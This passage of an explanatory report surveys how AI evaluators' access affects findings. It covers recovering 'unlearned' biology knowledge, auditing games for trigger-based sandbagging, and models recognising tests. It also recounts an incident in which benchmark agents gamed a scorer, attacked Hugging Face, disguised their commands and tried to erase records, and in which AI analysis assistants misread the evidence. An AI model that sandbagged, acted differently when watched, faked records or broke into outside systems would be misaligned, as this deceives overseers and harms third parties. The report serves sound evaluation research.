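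Certifying is much harder to justify, because a certificate depends on the score itself, not just the models' ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail a requirement for a 40-hour time horizon if cheating counted as failure, but pass if METR left those attempts out. Whether Astra met a requirement of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would depend on which harness the regulator meant. Naming the benchmark version, harness and scoring rule would make such requirements enforceable, but it wouldn't make an agent fit for a particular job. Requiring every agent to pass the same public test would also give every developer a reason to train for it.

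## How much access changes the findings

Supporters of deeper access argue that a model's outputs alone can fail to show what it is able or inclined to do. Researchers can test this by investigating the same question about the same models with different levels of access. The few experiments of this kind used fairly small models in which the researchers had planted or suppressed something, so they knew the right answer. Evidence about the largest models comes mainly from investigations inside companies, where nobody knew the right answer beforehand.

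### Knowledge that prompts can't reach

Developers sometimes use "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An evaluator then has to find out whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in a small open model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

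They then tried to bring the knowledge back in eleven ways. Five changed only the model's input, although some of these used gradients to find effective wording. The other six altered the model's activations or weights, for example by fine-tuning it on biology papers. The researchers measured the results with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

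| Model | Score before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best internal attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could change only the input would have concluded that representation rerouting worked, because a score of 28% is close to guessing, but altering the model would have revealed that most of the knowledge was still there.

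The fine-tuning probably revealed this knowledge instead of teaching it. It used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and the scores rose to about the original model's level but not much higher. With six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private input attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

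Deeper access did not always help. On the original model, whose capabilities had not been suppressed, the best input attack scored higher than the best internal one. Internal attacks also recovered little from the model with tamper attack resistance, but that method had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. When Che and colleagues used some attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would do, adding internal attacks raised the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.83.

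A result from fine-tuning can also overstate the danger. If customers can only send messages to a model, they may never exceed the 28% that the input attacks reached. The 66% figure is more relevant if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Che and colleagues defend the higher figure as a safety margin, like designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

All 65 models came from one model with eight billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. A parallel experiment on jailbreaks also favoured fine-tuning but covered only nine models. Casper had earlier led the argument for white-box access, but sceptics can repeat the tests because the team released 64 of its models.

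### A game of hidden underperformance

Che and colleagues knew that their models had started with the knowledge. But an outside evaluator who sees a low score usually doesn't know whether the model is hiding anything, and may wrongly accuse an honest model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues adapted the idea to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and added honest models designed to look suspicious.

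Most of these researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. Another team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. For the first 160 working hours, the investigators could read records of the models' tests, question the models and probe their activations. They then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers per test.

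The investigators estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A classification counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least 90% or an honest model at most 50%.

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
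| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

They got one model right before fine-tuning and two afterwards. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average.

Cedar fooled the investigators because its makers had trained it to copy a weaker model's answers when the trigger was absent. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it gave the right answer, 11, with the trigger and 8 without it. The wrong answer looked like a small model's genuine mistake, and the investigators declared Cedar the only model fit to release.

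The probes were more informative than the conversations. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, so the investigators gave them little weight. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have produced somewhat better predictions. The investigators had enough access to use probes but no good way to tell true alarms from false ones.

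Fine-tuning revealed that Cedar was holding back, since its scores jumped after it had seen a single correct answer. But fine-tuning also made the investigators less suspicious of Oak, the one model they had classified correctly. Oak held back only on the hacking tasks, and they ran out of time to fine-tune any model on those. Later analysis suggested that doing so would have exposed Oak. The investigators also had no time to fine-tune Yew, which would probably have made them less suspicious of it.

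More time would not have prevented every false alarm, because fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score rose. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training on other tests did not work reliably, so the evaluator needs a correct example of the task being tested.

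The experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of time, because the same investigators spent 80 more hours on the same models. Five models and one team are also too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Real sandbagging might be easier to catch if a model wrote down its plan, or harder to undo if the model resisted training. In a practice game with cruder sandbaggers, reading records and questioning the models mostly worked, though the investigators missed one.

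### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens conclusions drawn from outputs because the model may behave differently with real users. Suppose an agent breaks a shop's rules in 10% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. The tests will show a failure rate of 5% if it recognises half of them, and 0.5% if it recognises 95%. Running more tests of the same kind will make these estimates more precise but will not bring them closer to the real rate of 10%.

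A simulation can also make a model look less reliable than it is, because the model may behave worse if it infers that its actions have no consequences. Recognizing a test probably matters less for mistakes that an agent can't avoid. For example, an agent that misreads refund claims written in Polish is likely to misread them in a test as well.

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested by asking it, by looking for mentions of testing in its written reasoning, or by examining its activations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests; 413 did, and the other 333 came from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

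The wording of the questions affects the result. A set that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and using a fixed set lowered AUC by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model had taken part in the real conversations. For example, every model tested was more likely to accept Claude's conversations as genuine. Li and colleagues correct for both problems. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have thought about it while doing the work.

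Reading the model's reasoning avoids putting the idea into its head but misses awareness that it doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on two versions of Claude, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report:

| How the institute measured awareness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
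| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. Low rates in other studies should also be read as minimum estimates of awareness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), for instance, 11 of 15 models had rates of mentioning that they were being tested below 5% in every condition.

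Activations might reveal what the reasoning leaves out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test questions from real requests in all six open models they studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' responses to one honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention testing. The probes may, however, have been detecting other differences between exam questions and ordinary chat.

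*Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's internal analysis suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The accuracy of such a figure is hard to judge without a way to know what the model had recognised.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while leaving any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then used three families of methods to predict from the model's earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. None consistently did better than guessing, even though the researchers had complete access to the model.

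The symbol is an imperfect measure of awareness. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on a general knowledge test, only 5% on a test of harmful requests, and about 15% of real conversations. The model seems to have responded mainly to questions that looked like exam questions. These clues are conspicuous, so the failure is a bad sign for detecting subtler kinds of awareness.

Studies also differ on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress this awareness. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when the test gave it an opportunity. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. Both results could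 be right, because a model might respond to clues that it never mentions.

Access to activations could eventually let evaluators correct for a model's awareness of being tested, as well as measure it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests. They then adjusted its activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. But they had created the difference themselves and knew what a successful correction would look like.

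Some testers have judged their results too doubtful to use. Anthropic didn't publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model's output too often referred to the testing.

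### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can also learn from access to a company's systems and staff. Charnock and colleagues report that METR used such access to find previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what outside investigators could and couldn't learn about a later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

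On 7 July OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

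Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

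On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and the role of the benchmark. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent two days at OpenAI. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

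The return visits improved the evidence. At first, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could use these to study how the attackers behaved, but they were a poor guide to how many agents stayed out. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, from agents that had used the main message board. METR could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. It also discovered that a name it had taken for a stage of the agents' project belonged to one of the agents.

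METR had the agents' full written reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Without the reasoning, METR could easily have mistaken the attack for an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. But METR couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut that model down after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. With the model, METR could have repeated an agent's decision to join the attack with different instructions and seen whether the decision changed. Instead it had to rely on the reasons the agents had written down.

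### Handing the analysis to AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and a person would need about 100 hours to read two million of them, or roughly 1.5 million words. METR therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

These assistants made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The assistant studying it didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second assistant suggested that the first had exaggerated how worrying it was. METR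 saw no clear case of an assistant lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

METR's evidence is stronger for some conclusions than for others. It has very strong evidence that the agents collaborated on a large scale, because their messages survive. METR also traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. It could reconstruct the order of events and show that almost all the agents ran on two models.

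The figures for concealment are less certain. Some agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. The assistants detected this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed at least one case that METR knew about. All the examples were small experiments. METR couldn't rule out larger deceptions, since a successful one might leave no trace in the transcript. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering with their records ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly METR defined interest.

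OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR also said that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

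### Which limits came from access

Better access would have removed only some of the obstacles to the investigation:

| What limited the findings | Main cause | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR couldn't run the main model | Access | A secure copy for investigators |
| METR had to request data from OpenAI's systems | Access | Permission to search the systems directly |
| METR didn't study the model's training, OpenAI's safeguards or events after 13 July | Agreed scope | A wider set of questions |
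| Staff could check only part of the assistants' work | Time and staff | More people and a longer investigation |
| The assistants misread the evidence | Immature methods and lack of time | More reliable tools and more human checking |
| Some records were missing or false | The incident itself | Records that agents can't alter or erase |

METR couldn't investigate why the agents behaved as they did, because causes in training were outside the seven agreed questions. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many followed requests on the message board. According to The Decoder, METR has said that an investigation covering both an incident and its causes could take weeks or months.

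More access can also make a shortage of time worse. The new transcripts METR got on its last visit gave it a much fuller picture, but it had only two days to study them and couldn't repeat some earlier experiments on the larger set. METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI assistants' errors, but it accepts that three people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

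Even unlimited access and time would not have produced a complete record, because most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Often the agent's working environment had reset and erased the latest entries. Some agents had tried to trigger such resets to remove evidence that they had seen the flags, though METR found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July.
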